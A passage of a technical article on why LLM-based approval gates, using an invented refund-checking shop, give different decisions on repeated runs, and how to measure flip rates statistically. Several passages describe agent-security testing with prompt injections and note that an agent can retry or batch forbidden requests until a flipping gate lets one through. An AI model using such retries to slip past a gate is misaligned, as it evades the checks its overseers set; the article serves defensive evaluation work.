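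A fixed seed makes the software draw the same random number on every run, but the answer repeats reliably only if the model's scores repeat too. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and answers "plausible" if the number is below the probability of that answer, which is 0.9002 at temperature 1. If the seed produces 0.35, a tiny change in the probability doesn't affect the answer. But if the seed produces 0.8999 and the probability falls from 0.9002 to 0.8998, the answer changes to "implausible".

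The refund gate turns the judge's one word into a decision. Instead of drawing a word, another gate might compare the probability of "plausible" with a threshold such as 0.5. Some developers have the model write out its reasoning, then take the verdict from the end of the text. Small changes in the scores can change the decision in all three designs.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. They round after every addition, so the total can depend on the order in which they add. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example:

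$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

Writing out $10^{20} + 0.1$ takes 22 digits. The usual format holds about 16, so on the left the 0.1 disappears before the subtraction.

Ordinary sums show the same effect on a smaller scale. A computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4, which is exactly 101.2. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 at every step and ends with 100. If it adds each half of the list first, it gets 100 and 0.8, and their sum of 100.8 rounds to 101.

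A language model's scores come from billions of such operations. Many models store their numbers in formats with only two or three significant digits, although the chips often keep more digits while adding.

The same numbers combined in the same order always round the same way, so rounding can make a computer's results differ only if something changes the order. According to the forum post, most operations in a language model give bitwise identical results when run twice on the same data.

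For a long time, the usual explanation was parallel processing. A graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once, and the order in which its parts finish can vary. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, a preprint from a philosophy of science archive, attributes the variation to this arbitrary order. Willison (2025) writes that he had believed the same, but changed his mind after reading *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 paper by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

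Finishing order matters only if processors add their results to a shared total as soon as each is ready, an operation called an atomic add. In passages that Willison quotes, Thinking Machines argues that running a language model usually involves no atomic adds. It says the main cause is varying load, which changes the number of requests that a server processes together. Servers that use ordinary processors or Google's AI chips have the same problem.

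vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for a widely used program that runs language models on servers, describes an exception. The program has a special mode that replaces atomic adds in the part of the calculation that handles LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adapts a model to a particular task. If the shop adapted its judge with LoRA and used the normal mode, both explanations could apply.

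### How other people's requests change the sum

A server groups requests into batches because a GPU processes them much faster that way, and batch size depends on how many people are using the service. When a batch is small, the software may split one long sum among several parts of the chip so that none sits idle, whereas with a large batch each part can compute a whole sum. If the server were the three-digit computer, the same refund claim might get a total of 101 at night, when few others are using it, and 100 at midday.

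LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this mechanism in SGLang, another program for running models on servers. The batch size affects how the software splits a sum into blocks, which affects the rounding. Other users' requests affect the shop's result only through their number and length, because their text never enters the shop's prompt.

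Servers read long prompts in chunks, and where a prompt is cut can depend on the other prompts that arrive with it. In an example from LMSYS, two prompts of 6,000 tokens each arrive together and a chunk can hold 8,192 tokens. The server fills the first chunk with all of one prompt and the first 2,192 tokens of the other. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, needs to process text in blocks of 2,048 tokens to give repeatable results, but this chunk ends 144 tokens into the other prompt's second block. A shorter first prompt would have moved the cut and changed how the sums for the other prompt were grouped. SGLang's deterministic mode ends the chunk at a block boundary and leaves the whole second block for the next chunk.

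LMSYS tested normal and deterministic modes on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, with 50 trials per test and three different attention programs. In normal mode, a single prompt in batches of varying size produced three or four different outputs. A harder test mixed prompts of different lengths from the same long text. The 2,048-token version produced between 10 and 18 different outputs, depending on the attention program. In deterministic mode, every test produced exactly one output.

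These results support the batch explanation, at least for this model, because the variation disappeared once the software always grouped its sums the same way. However, the results are counts of different texts, and two differently worded texts can end in the same verdict.

### Close to the threshold

Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that a change of batch can move any score. At temperature 0, a one-word answer can change only if the two scores satisfy

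$$|z_1 - z_2| \le 2\varepsilon$$

because at worst the higher score falls by $\varepsilon$ and the lower one rises by $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. The cracked tank has a gap of 2.2, so no amount of traffic will change that answer. But a customer who writes only "it doesn't work properly" might get scores of 7.31 for "plausible" and 7.29 for "implausible". On a busier server the scores might be 7.30 and 7.31, and the gate would send the claim to a human.

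A gate that compares a score $s$ with a threshold $\tau$ can change its decision between runs if $|s - \tau| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most the score can move. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and can move by 0.01, about 2% of requests are close enough to the threshold for the decision to flip. The share is smaller if most requests are clear-cut and score near 0 or 1.

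An agent whose request just misses the threshold can benefit from repeating it, because the server puts the repeated request in a new batch and its score may then cross the threshold. An agent that sends many requests at once also changes the batches its requests are in.

The shop could make flips less harmful with a buffer zone, for example by escalating every claim that scores between 0.45 and 0.55 and denying everything below 0.45. A small change in score could then no longer turn a denial directly into a payment. A score near 0.55 could still flip between allow and escalate, however. Rounding the score doesn't prevent flips either, since 0.549 rounds to 0.5 and 0.551 to 0.6.

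Written reasoning is riskier, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose two options for the seventh word of the judge's reasoning have nearly equal scores. On one run it writes "The crack could have happened in transit", and on another "The crack could have happened in use". The two runs then continue from different texts, so their later scores can differ by far more than a rounding error, and they may reach different verdicts.

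A rough calculation shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose that at each token there is a 0.1% chance that two runs will diverge. A one-word answer then differs between the runs in 0.1% of cases. For 300 tokens of reasoning, the chance that the texts diverge somewhere is

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26$$

Many of the diverging texts will still end in the same verdict. But if one in ten of them ends in a different verdict, the verdict changes in 2.6% of cases, 26 times as often as the one-word answer does.

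*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* describes a similar process, in which a deep network amplifies tiny numerical differences into visibly different behaviour. That part of its account can be right even if Thinking Machines is right about the source of the differences.

### Making the arithmetic repeat

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. The three-digit computer, for example, could always split its list in half, even when it is busy. Thinking Machines rewrote the main operations that involve long sums to do this and calls the result batch-invariant. According to Willison, its published code runs Qwen3-8B deterministically on vLLM. The batch would then no longer affect the shop's decision and could be left out of the declared state $S$.

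Using one order for every batch size slows the model down, because an order that suits a small batch may be slow for a large one. LMSYS cites a slowdown of 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version and reports an average of 34.35% for its own. That average covers only two of the three attention programs that LMSYS tested. The third slowed down by about 48%, and the average for all three is about 39%.

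The model also wrote between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens per request in these tests. A judge that answers in one word spends nearly all its time processing the prompt, so its slowdown could be quite different. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. A shop that checks a few hundred refunds a day would probably accept the delay, but a company that screens every action of thousands of agents might not.

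Deterministic operation doesn't require temperature 0. SGLang lets the user attach a seed to each request. From the seed it computes a random-looking number $g_i$ for each token, adds it to the token's score and picks the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i \right)$$

If the numbers $g_i$ follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this method picks each token with exactly the probability $p_i$ from the earlier formula. The same prompt and seed always give the same token, as long as the scores are also the same. The shop could use this method for the judge that runs fifteen times with fifteen fixed seeds.

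vLLM offers a similar mode, which an operator turns on with a single setting. It runs on recent NVIDIA chips and on some AMD and Intel ones. In 2025, SGLang's mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. vLLM's list of tested models now includes several, among them DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. vLLM warns that the mode may reduce performance but gives no figure.

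The mode is still in beta, and a setting meant to ensure determinism can fail to do so. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 chip with the setting turned on, but passed on other hardware. The test ran the same prompt at temperature 0 in two ways that should have produced identical outputs. In one, the model wrote one token at a time. In the other, a smaller model guessed several tokens ahead and the main model checked them four at a time. The post's title attributes the failure to batch invariance.

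Even when it works, batch invariance removes only the differences caused by batching. Neither LMSYS nor vLLM guarantees the same result on two kinds of chip, which may divide the sums differently.

All of this assumes that the shop runs the model itself. If it rents a model through a provider's service, it can't switch on a batch-invariant mode unless the provider offers one. It can still set the temperature to 0, fix a seed if the service accepts one, and measure how often the decision changes for the same input.

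### How often decisions change

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how often two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, gave different verdicts on the same input. Each model judged 29 pairs of answers to questions about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. It compared every pair 50 times at temperature 1, and could pick either answer or declare a tie. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's most common verdict on the same pair.

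Yagubyan calls this share the flip rate and concludes that roughly one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. In fact, two runs disagree more often than that. If 14% of the verdicts on a pair favour one answer and 86% favour the other, the probability that two runs differ is

$$2 \times 0.14 \times 0.86 \approx 0.24$$

Flip rates also varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10. Each model had a flip rate above 20% on eight pairs. The highest rate was 56%, which is possible only because a tie counted as a third verdict. Near-ties were common because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and both averaged more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. Judges would probably be more consistent on clear-cut refund claims.

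The separate scores for the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Suppose a gate allows every claim that scores at least 8 out of 10, and one claim's scores average 8.3. If the scores follow a bell curve with that spread, the gate will refuse the claim in about three out of ten runs.

At temperature 0, with ten trials per pair, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven pairs, and on one of them half the trials differed from the most common verdict. Yagubyan suspects that rounding and batching in OpenAI's service caused these changes but did not test this.

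Another possible cause is that the study showed the two answers in random order. Even a deterministic judge can change its verdict when the order changes if it is biased toward the first answer, and Yagubyan found such a bias in GPT-4o-mini. The flip rates therefore probably overstate how much verdicts vary on identical input.

Yagubyan proposes running the judge several times and taking a majority vote. On average, 11 trials were enough to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 trials were not enough to reach 95%.

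Yagubyan also describes temperature 0 as necessary but not sufficient for consistent judging. However, it isn't necessary, because SGLang's seeded draws repeat at any temperature.

Decision models are a recent alternative to judges that write text. The developer defines questions with fixed sets of answers, and the model returns a probability for every answer in a single pass. The company TypeSafe introduced this type of model with Jev in September 2026, and Perplexity, Cloudflare and others soon released their own. A decision model doesn't sample tokens or write reasoning in which an early difference could grow, but small differences in the arithmetic can still change its probabilities.

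In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested how consistently five of these models answer 50 items from JudgeBench, which asks a judge to pick the correct answer from two. Subramanian sent each item twice to every model's hosted service, without caching, so the second reply was not a stored copy of the first.

| Model | Same choice both times | Exactly the same probabilities | Largest change in the probability of an answer |
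|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| DReX-Max | 100% | 62% | 0.089 |
| Jev 1.14 | 100% | 36% | 0.070 |
| Mercury-Decide | 100% | 28% | 0.063 |
| d1-ultra | 96% | 0% | 0.111 |

Three of d1-ultra's items had failed calls, and two of the remaining 47 choices changed, which gives its 96%. For the other four models, the probabilities never moved enough to change which answer was more likely. A gate with a different threshold might have been less stable. For example, if a gate blocks requests at 0.70 and Jev returns 0.68 on one call, a rise of 0.07 on the next call would give 0.75, and the gate would block the same request. Subramanian also warns that results based on probability thresholds are noisier than the choices.

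The experiment can't distinguish batching from other causes, such as a second server with different hardware. Two calls per item would also miss most rare flips.

Switching to a judge that doesn't write out its reasoning may also reduce accuracy. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 picked the correct answer in 84.4% of the JudgeBench comparisons without reasoning and in 93.1% with it. The best decision model, d1-ultra, reached 84.6% on its own but was the least repeatable of the five.

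In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) resubmitted unchanged inputs to five general language models, which changed their decisions in 1.5% to 8.6% of comparisons, depending on the model and task. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that the researchers ran on their own hardware, gave the same answer in all 400 of its comparisons on emails.

### Learned models that always repeat

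Llama Guard 3, like other language models, learned its behaviour from data. Learning alone doesn't make a model's answers vary, because its weights are fixed numbers after training and it calculates its output from those numbers and the input.

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) describes a trained network that advises a university on which students need help. The network has 624,261 weights, thousands of times fewer than a typical language model. Atkinson works for Verificate, an Australian company, and argues for his own design in the preprint. The network receives 12 numbers about a student, such as test scores and how late the student hands in work. It calculates a score for each of five actions, including a call from a tutor and no action, and the software takes the action with the highest score.

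The shop could build a similar gate from the amount, the age of the order and the customer's past refunds. The written reason would be harder to include because something has to turn it into numbers first. Atkinson's full design uses a language model for that step, but his experiments took the 12 numbers directly from structured records. The repeatability he reports therefore doesn't cover turning text, such as a student's emails or an adviser's notes, into numbers.

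Atkinson gives the network a flip rate of 0% and calls its action "provably identical" whenever two of its inputs, the 12 numbers and a target for the student's results, are the same. He argues that the network's calculation is deterministic and that picking the highest of the same five scores always gives the same action. The second claim is true, but it is equally true of a language model at temperature 0. The first is an assumption, and it fails when a server changes the order of its additions.

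The assumption is reasonable for a setup like the one he describes, where a single processor core runs one fixed file. He stores the network in ONNX, a common format that lists the operations to perform but doesn't fix the order of the additions inside each one. That order depends on the software and the chip. A software update, a new processor or a program that handles many students at once could change the rounding, so a student whose top two scores were nearly equal might get a different action. "Provably" is justified only for a named version of the software on named hardware, and only if someone has checked that this combination always adds in the same order.

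The claim also omits the time step, which the network receives along with the 12 numbers and the target. The same numbers could therefore lead to a different action at another point in the course.

A developer who needs the same result on every machine can build a small network that calculates only with integers. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as the totals stay within the format's range. The developer has to replace operations that normally produce fractions, which may reduce accuracy.

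Atkinson's comparison with language models is less reliable than his argument about the network. One table gives flip rates of 11.0%, 2.1% and 6.6% for three systems based on GPT-4o, while another gives 2.9%, 0.8% and 0.2% for the same three.

By Atkinson's argument, the network in his first experiment was just as repeatable, although its advice was poor. Because of an error, he exported the network with untrained weights, and two weeks into the course its advice matched the reference policy for only 8.6% of students. After he fixed the export and retrained the network, its advice matched for 99.8% of another group of students.

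## What repeated runs can show

Atkinson could argue that his network's results are repeatable because of how it calculates them. A team that uses a provider's model as its judge can't inspect the servers, so it has to submit the same claims many times and count how often the decisions differ.

### Running the test

A repeated-run test of the refund gate has five steps:

1. Choose the claims. A random sample of real claims shows how often decisions change in everyday use. The shop can add vague claims and claims the gate must refuse, but it should report those separately, because the test contains more of them than real traffic does.
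2. Freeze the state by restoring a snapshot before every run, and save a hash of the request, policy and state with each result.
3. Run every claim $N$ times, with $N$ fixed in advance.
4. Compare the decisions, including any obligations and reason codes.
5. Count crashes, time-outs and unreadable answers separately.

Ordinary records contain few requests that a gate should refuse, so the tester may have to invent them. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) automates this for AgentDojo, a test suite in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks. For each task, the software generates calls that the task doesn't need, such as reading the wrong file or paying an attacker's account, and sends them directly to the gate. The test can therefore cover dangerous requests that no agent made.

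In the third step, the shop should run the whole list once before repeating it, and spread the rounds over a day or more. Ten runs of one claim in the same second probably happen under similar traffic on the provider's servers and may agree only for that reason.

Agent Security Bench, a suite that tests whether agents obey malicious instructions, shows why the fifth step is needed. It records each attack only as a success or a failure. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, describe four runs in which a formatting problem made the server reject all 400 requests. No request reached a model, yet the suite reported that 0% of attacks had succeeded, which is a perfect score. They now mark such cases as inconclusive.

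When a fail-closed gate escalates a claim because the judge timed out, the shop should count that run when measuring the whole gate but not when measuring the judge alone.

If two runs with matching hashes produce different decisions, the gate is not deterministic. The shop usually also wants to know how often decisions change and on which claims.

### Measures of agreement

In this invented example, the shop runs each of five claims ten times with no failures, and staff have marked the right decision for each claim.

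| Claim | Right decision | First run | Allow | Escalate | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Cracked tank, 480 euros | Allow | Allow | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Cracked tank, 520 euros | Deny | Deny | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C. "The tank cracked when I dropped it" | Escalate | Allow | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| D. "It doesn't work properly" | Escalate | Allow | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| E. "It leaks a little" | Allow | Allow | 9 | 1 | 0 |

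**Agreement with the first run** is the share of later runs that repeat the first decision. Claims A, B and C each have nine matches out of nine, D has one and E has eight, so the total is 36 out of 45, or 80%. This measure depends heavily on which run happens to come first. If one of D's eight escalations had come first, D would have had seven matches and the total would have been 93%.

**Total agreement** is the share of claims on which all ten runs agree. Here it is three out of five, or 60%. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* to test five models that are now old. They ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on only 50% of college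 mathematics questions. On the mathematics questions, the full text of its reply was never identical across all ten runs.

The chance that all runs agree falls as the number of runs grows. If a gate allows a claim with probability 0.9 on each run, two runs agree 82% of the time, but ten runs all agree only 35% of the time. Agreement rates from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

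**Pairwise disagreement** avoids this problem. If a gate allows a claim with probability $q$ and otherwise escalates it, two independent runs differ when one allows and the other escalates, which can happen in either order:

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

With the observed shares, the formula gives 32% for D, 18% for E and zero for the others, an average of 10%. It slightly underestimates disagreement when $q$ comes from only a few runs. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 16 differ for D and 9 for E, so the average from direct counting is 11%.

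This average is an estimate of the rerun floor, the share of decisions that change between two passes through the same list when nothing declared has changed. Bounite and Iklassov measured floors of 13.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon on Agent Security Bench, using the models' public services. Their figures measure changes in whether an attack on an agent succeeded, so a gate built on the same models could have a very different floor.

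When the shop changes something, it needs to compare the result with the floor, the share of decisions that differ between runs of the same setup. If it rewrites the judge's prompt and 12% of decisions differ from the previous pass, the new prompt may have had no effect, since about 11% would have changed anyway. Comparing one pass with another can also miss a real effect. Suppose the new prompt raises a claim's chance of approval from 50% to 60%. An old run and a new run then differ half the time, as often as two old runs do. To detect the change, the shop has to run both versions many times and compare how often each approves the claim.

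**pass^k and pass@k** measure correctness as well as agreement. For $k$ runs of the same claim, pass^k is the probability that all of them are right, and pass@k is the probability that at least one is. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, credits pass^k to τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. If $c$ of $n$ runs were right, the estimates for one claim are

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

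where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. Averaged over the five claims, they give:

| $k$ | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 54% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |

The gate wrongly allowed Claim C every time, so the claim scores zero on both measures, even though it is perfectly stable by the other measures. For a gate, pass^k is usually the more useful of the two, because the shop acts on a single decision and gains nothing if another run would have been right.

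The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can be large. In *MobileCybench* (2026), agents tried to build working exploits for flaws in mobile apps. Each configuration got two attempts and counted as successful if either one worked. On the Nextcloud Talk app, eight configurations succeeded by that standard, but only one succeeded both times.

### One run per task

Tests of agent security often run each task only once. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, examined how reliable single-run results are for prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads. They replayed tasks from AgentDojo exactly up to the point where the agent first read the hidden instruction, then let the agent continue from there four or eight times.

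When Qwen, Nemotron and Llama models acted without writing out their reasoning first, two runs from the same point had the same outcome in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. With reasoning, the range was 65% to 94%, so a rerun could have a different outcome up to 35% of the time.

A majority vote over several runs is more reliable than a single run. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, identifying the more likely outcome with 90% probability took 3 to 11 runs per task on three of the four groups of tasks. For one Nemotron model, it took 17 runs.

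Small differences between systems were especially hard to measure. On the travel tasks, reasoning lowered the share of successful attacks by 4.6 percentage points. But comparisons based on single runs showed an increase 14% of the time, and less than half of that reduction 25% of the time.

These figures come from agents, which often take several steps after reading the instruction, whereas a judge in a gate answers once. The agents also chose their words by random sampling, so some of the variation was deliberate. Most of the models were small, and the tests with reasoning had only four runs per starting point.

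Bounite and Iklassov write that *Attack Success Rate Is Not a Number* (Pathade, Pawar and Patil, 2026) found that most papers on agent security report neither repeated runs nor any measure of variation, and that single runs can rank defences in the wrong order. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 60,000 attempts at programming tasks in which scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points.

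Bounite and Iklassov also measured how much repetition helps. They made a random set of attacks fail in some of an agent's recorded runs to simulate a defence with a known effect. When they compared one run with the simulated defence to one without it, a standard statistical test detected a 3-point effect in 29.5% of 2,000 trials. With six runs on each side, a test based on the averages detected it every time.

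### When no decision changes

Suppose the gate allows the coffee-machine refund in all ten runs. Let $p$ be the probability that a run departs from the claim's usual decision. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no departure in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

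The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs with no change | 95% upper limit on $p$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Ten agreeing runs don't rule out a disagreement rate of 26%, because a claim with that rate would still produce ten agreeing runs about one time in twenty. This doesn't mean the rate is likely to be that high.

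If the gate allows a claim 90% of the time, the probability that it allows the claim in all ten runs is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Suppose a tester who sees the decision change repeats the whole ten-run test, up to three times in all, and reports only a test in which the decision stayed the same. The chance of such a report rises to 72%. The shop should therefore fix the number of runs beforehand and report all of them.

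The same equation shows how many runs it takes to find a rare change. To see at least one departure with 95% probability when $p$ is 1%, the shop needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

which means 299 runs. For a rate of 0.1% it needs 2,995.

Published intervals for the same data can differ because statisticians calculate them in different ways. Suppose eight out of eight runs agree. The usual textbook method estimates the uncertainty from the variation in the sample. There is none, so it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which is absurd after eight runs. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against malicious prompts, uses the Wilson interval instead because the textbook method works badly for shares near 0 or 1. For an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, the Wilson limits are

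$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. When all runs agree, $\hat p$ is 1 and the lower limit simplifies to

$$\frac{n}{n+z^2} = \frac{8}{8+3.84} \approx 68\%$$

The exact method instead sets the lower limit at the true share for which eight agreements in eight runs would have a probability of 2.5%, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for error at each end. That limit is $0.025^{1/8}$, or about 63%. The exact method is more cautious because it guarantees at least 95% coverage, while the Wilson interval is designed to give about 95% on average. By either method, eight agreeing runs are compatible with a gate that decides differently about three times in ten.

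The Wilson formula also works when some decisions change. If 3 of 300 runs produce a different decision than usual, the observed rate is 1% and the interval is about 0.3% to 2.9%.

These limits assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. A limit based on a thousand runs on a quiet night at the shop may not hold on a busy afternoon. The limits also apply only to the wording tested. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rephrasing prompts without changing their meaning caused 11 to 58 times as much variation in scores as rerunning them unchanged.

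### Many claims or many runs

With a budget of 1,000 runs, the shop could run 10 claims 100 times each or 500 claims twice each. Suppose 5% of its claims are so unclear that the judge is equally likely to decide either way, while the rest always get the same decision. A random sample of 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no unclear ones, in which case even 100 runs of each will show no disagreements. A sample of 500 will contain about 25 unclear claims. Two runs will disagree on about half of those, so the shop can expect 12 or 13 disagreements.

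That is a disagreement rate of 2.5%, but two runs per claim aren't enough to show where it comes from. The disagreements could come from a few unclear claims, or from the judge departing from its usual decision 1.3% of the time on every claim. To find out, the shop can run the dozen or so claims that got different decisions another 50 times each. Unclear claims will split about evenly, while the others will nearly always get the same decision. The shop should leave the original two runs out of the new count, since it picked these claims because those runs disagreed.

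If the shop wants only the overall share of claims that the gate allows, it shouldn't repeat claims at all. Let $B$ be the variance between claims in their probability of being allowed, and $W$ the average variance between runs of the same claim. With 1,000 runs in total and $k$ runs per claim, the variance of the estimated share is

$$\frac{kB + W}{1000}$$

This is smallest when $k = 1$. The shop has to repeat claims only because a single run of each cannot separate $W$ from $B$.

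Jia and colleagues split the variance in their agents' outcomes in the same way. With Qwen3-8B, 91% of the variance lay between starting points when the model didn't write out its reasoning, and 62% when it did. Repeating tasks is more worthwhile when the model writes out its reasoning, because more of the variation then occurs between runs of the same task.

The limit from a test with no changes also depends on what is being estimated. Suppose the shop runs 200 randomly chosen claims ten times each and sees no changes. The limit on $p$ for any one of these claims is still 26%, but the limit on the average across all 200 is about 0.15%, because it rests on 2,000 runs. Up to 1.5% of similar claims outside the test might show a change within ten runs, because that limit rests on only 200 claims. By the same reasoning, a decision model that never changed its choice in Subramanian's test of 50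 items run twice could still change it on nearly 6% of similar items.

The average rate of changed decisions can be low even if the decision on one claim is very unstable. If the gate departed from its usual decision 20% of the time on one of the 200 claims and never on the others, the average would be only 0.1%. There would also be an 11% chance that all ten runs on that one claim gave the same decision.

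### What averages hide

Averages can stay almost constant while many individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times with the same configuration. The average quality score was 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. But of 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, 1 failed every time and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

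The overall attack success rate can stay the same between runs even when individual results change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Bounite and Iklassov compared two runs of the model Gemma-3-27B that differed only in a random seed used by the test software. In both runs, 8.2% of attacks succeeded, although 7% of the individual results differed.

Averaging over many cases also reduces the noise. If $D$ is the average pairwise disagreement, $C$ the number of cases and $K$ the number of runs of each, and the cases vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is

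$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2CK}}$$

In one experiment, two runs of an agent disagreed on 13.6% of 400 cases. The standard deviation of a single run's success rate, estimated from that disagreement, is only 1.3 percentage points. The success rate can therefore look steady between runs even though about one result in seven changes.

*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran 60 attacks on agents three times and found that the overall success rate was fairly stable, which supports using that rate. In 16 of 30 categories, the number of successful attacks was the same in all three runs. But different attacks may have succeeded each time, so equal counts don't show that individual results are stable.

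The shop can use an average to estimate how many claims its staff will have to review. But an average can hide an unstable decision, and a single one could affect a customer or be exploited by an attacker. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the worst case, the variance and the frequency of security-critical failures along with the average. The shop should also list the claims whose decisions changed, so that staff can look for a cause or write a rule to handle those claims.

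### Which way a decision changes

In the invented results, 3 of the 50 decisions differed from the usual decision for the same claim. Two allowed claim D to be paid without the human check it needed. The third delayed a refund to customer E that the gate normally allows. The 6% flip rate counts all three equally, although a wrong payment is usually harder to reverse than a delay.

The shop should therefore calculate two rates. The gate usually refuses or escalates claims B and D, but it allowed them in 2 of 20 runs, or 10%. It usually allows A, C and E, but it did not allow them in 1 of 30 runs, or 3%. When staff know the right decision, the shop should compare each run with that decision instead of the usual one. Otherwise claim C counts as stable even though every payment on it was a mistake.

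A combined rate is most misleading when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests are forbidden, and 1% of all decisions differ from the gate's usual decision on the same request. If all of those differences are on forbidden requests, the gate allows forbidden requests 20% of the time. An agent that makes the same forbidden request 20 times then has a 99% chance of getting it through at least once.

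Retries also raise the number of test runs the shop needs. To keep the chance of an approval within 20 tries below 5%, the chance on each try must be below about 0.26%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 1,169 refusals in a row for the same request.

Judges that rarely change their decisions can still change them in the most harmful way. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven judges the same 98 proposed actions with the evidence in different orders. For the three most stable judges, every change was between allowing an action and blocking it, never to or from the middle option of asking the user.

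The harm also depends on the action. Sharma and colleagues give each unnecessary call a weight, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects funds or a third party. Their leakage score is the weighted share of unnecessary calls that a gate allows. They score refusals of necessary calls separately, because a gate that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The leakage score changed when they ran the same calls through the gates again. Two gates differed by less than 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a single run is weak evidence for ranking gates that close together.

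A tester can extend this score to repeated runs by multiplying each weight by the share of runs in which the gate allowed the call. A forbidden transfer that gets through in one run out of ten then counts as 2.7, which is higher than the combined score of two unnecessary reads that the gate allows in every run.

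## What repeated runs cannot show

A score weighted by harm requires someone to have already judged which calls a task needs, and repeated runs don't provide that judgement. They show how often a gate makes the same decision when a test request is repeated under the test conditions. A gate that makes the same decision on a request in a thousand runs may be wrong every time, and a new server or a rewording of the policy may still change that decision.

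### Consistent and wrong

*Replayable Financial Agents* compared agents' consistency with their accuracy. In the March 2026 version, Khatchadourian, a researcher at IBM, gave seven language models up to three financial tasks of 50 cases each. He generally ran each case three to eight times at temperature 0, for 4,705 runs in total.

In one task, the agent looked up a flagged transaction and decided whether to escalate, dismiss or investigate it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, made the same decision in every run of each of the 50 cases, but it was right in only 38% of them. Dismissing every alert would have been right in 50%. The model's recorded decision was "investigate" in 76% of cases, although that was the right answer in only 20%. Some of these decisions may have come from the software, which defaulted to "investigate" when it could not parse a reply.

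A tester can notice such a habit without knowing the right answers. Khatchadourian uses the normalised entropy of the decisions, where $p_d$ is the share of cases that received decision $d$:

$$\frac{-\sum_d p_d \ln p_d}{\ln 3}$$

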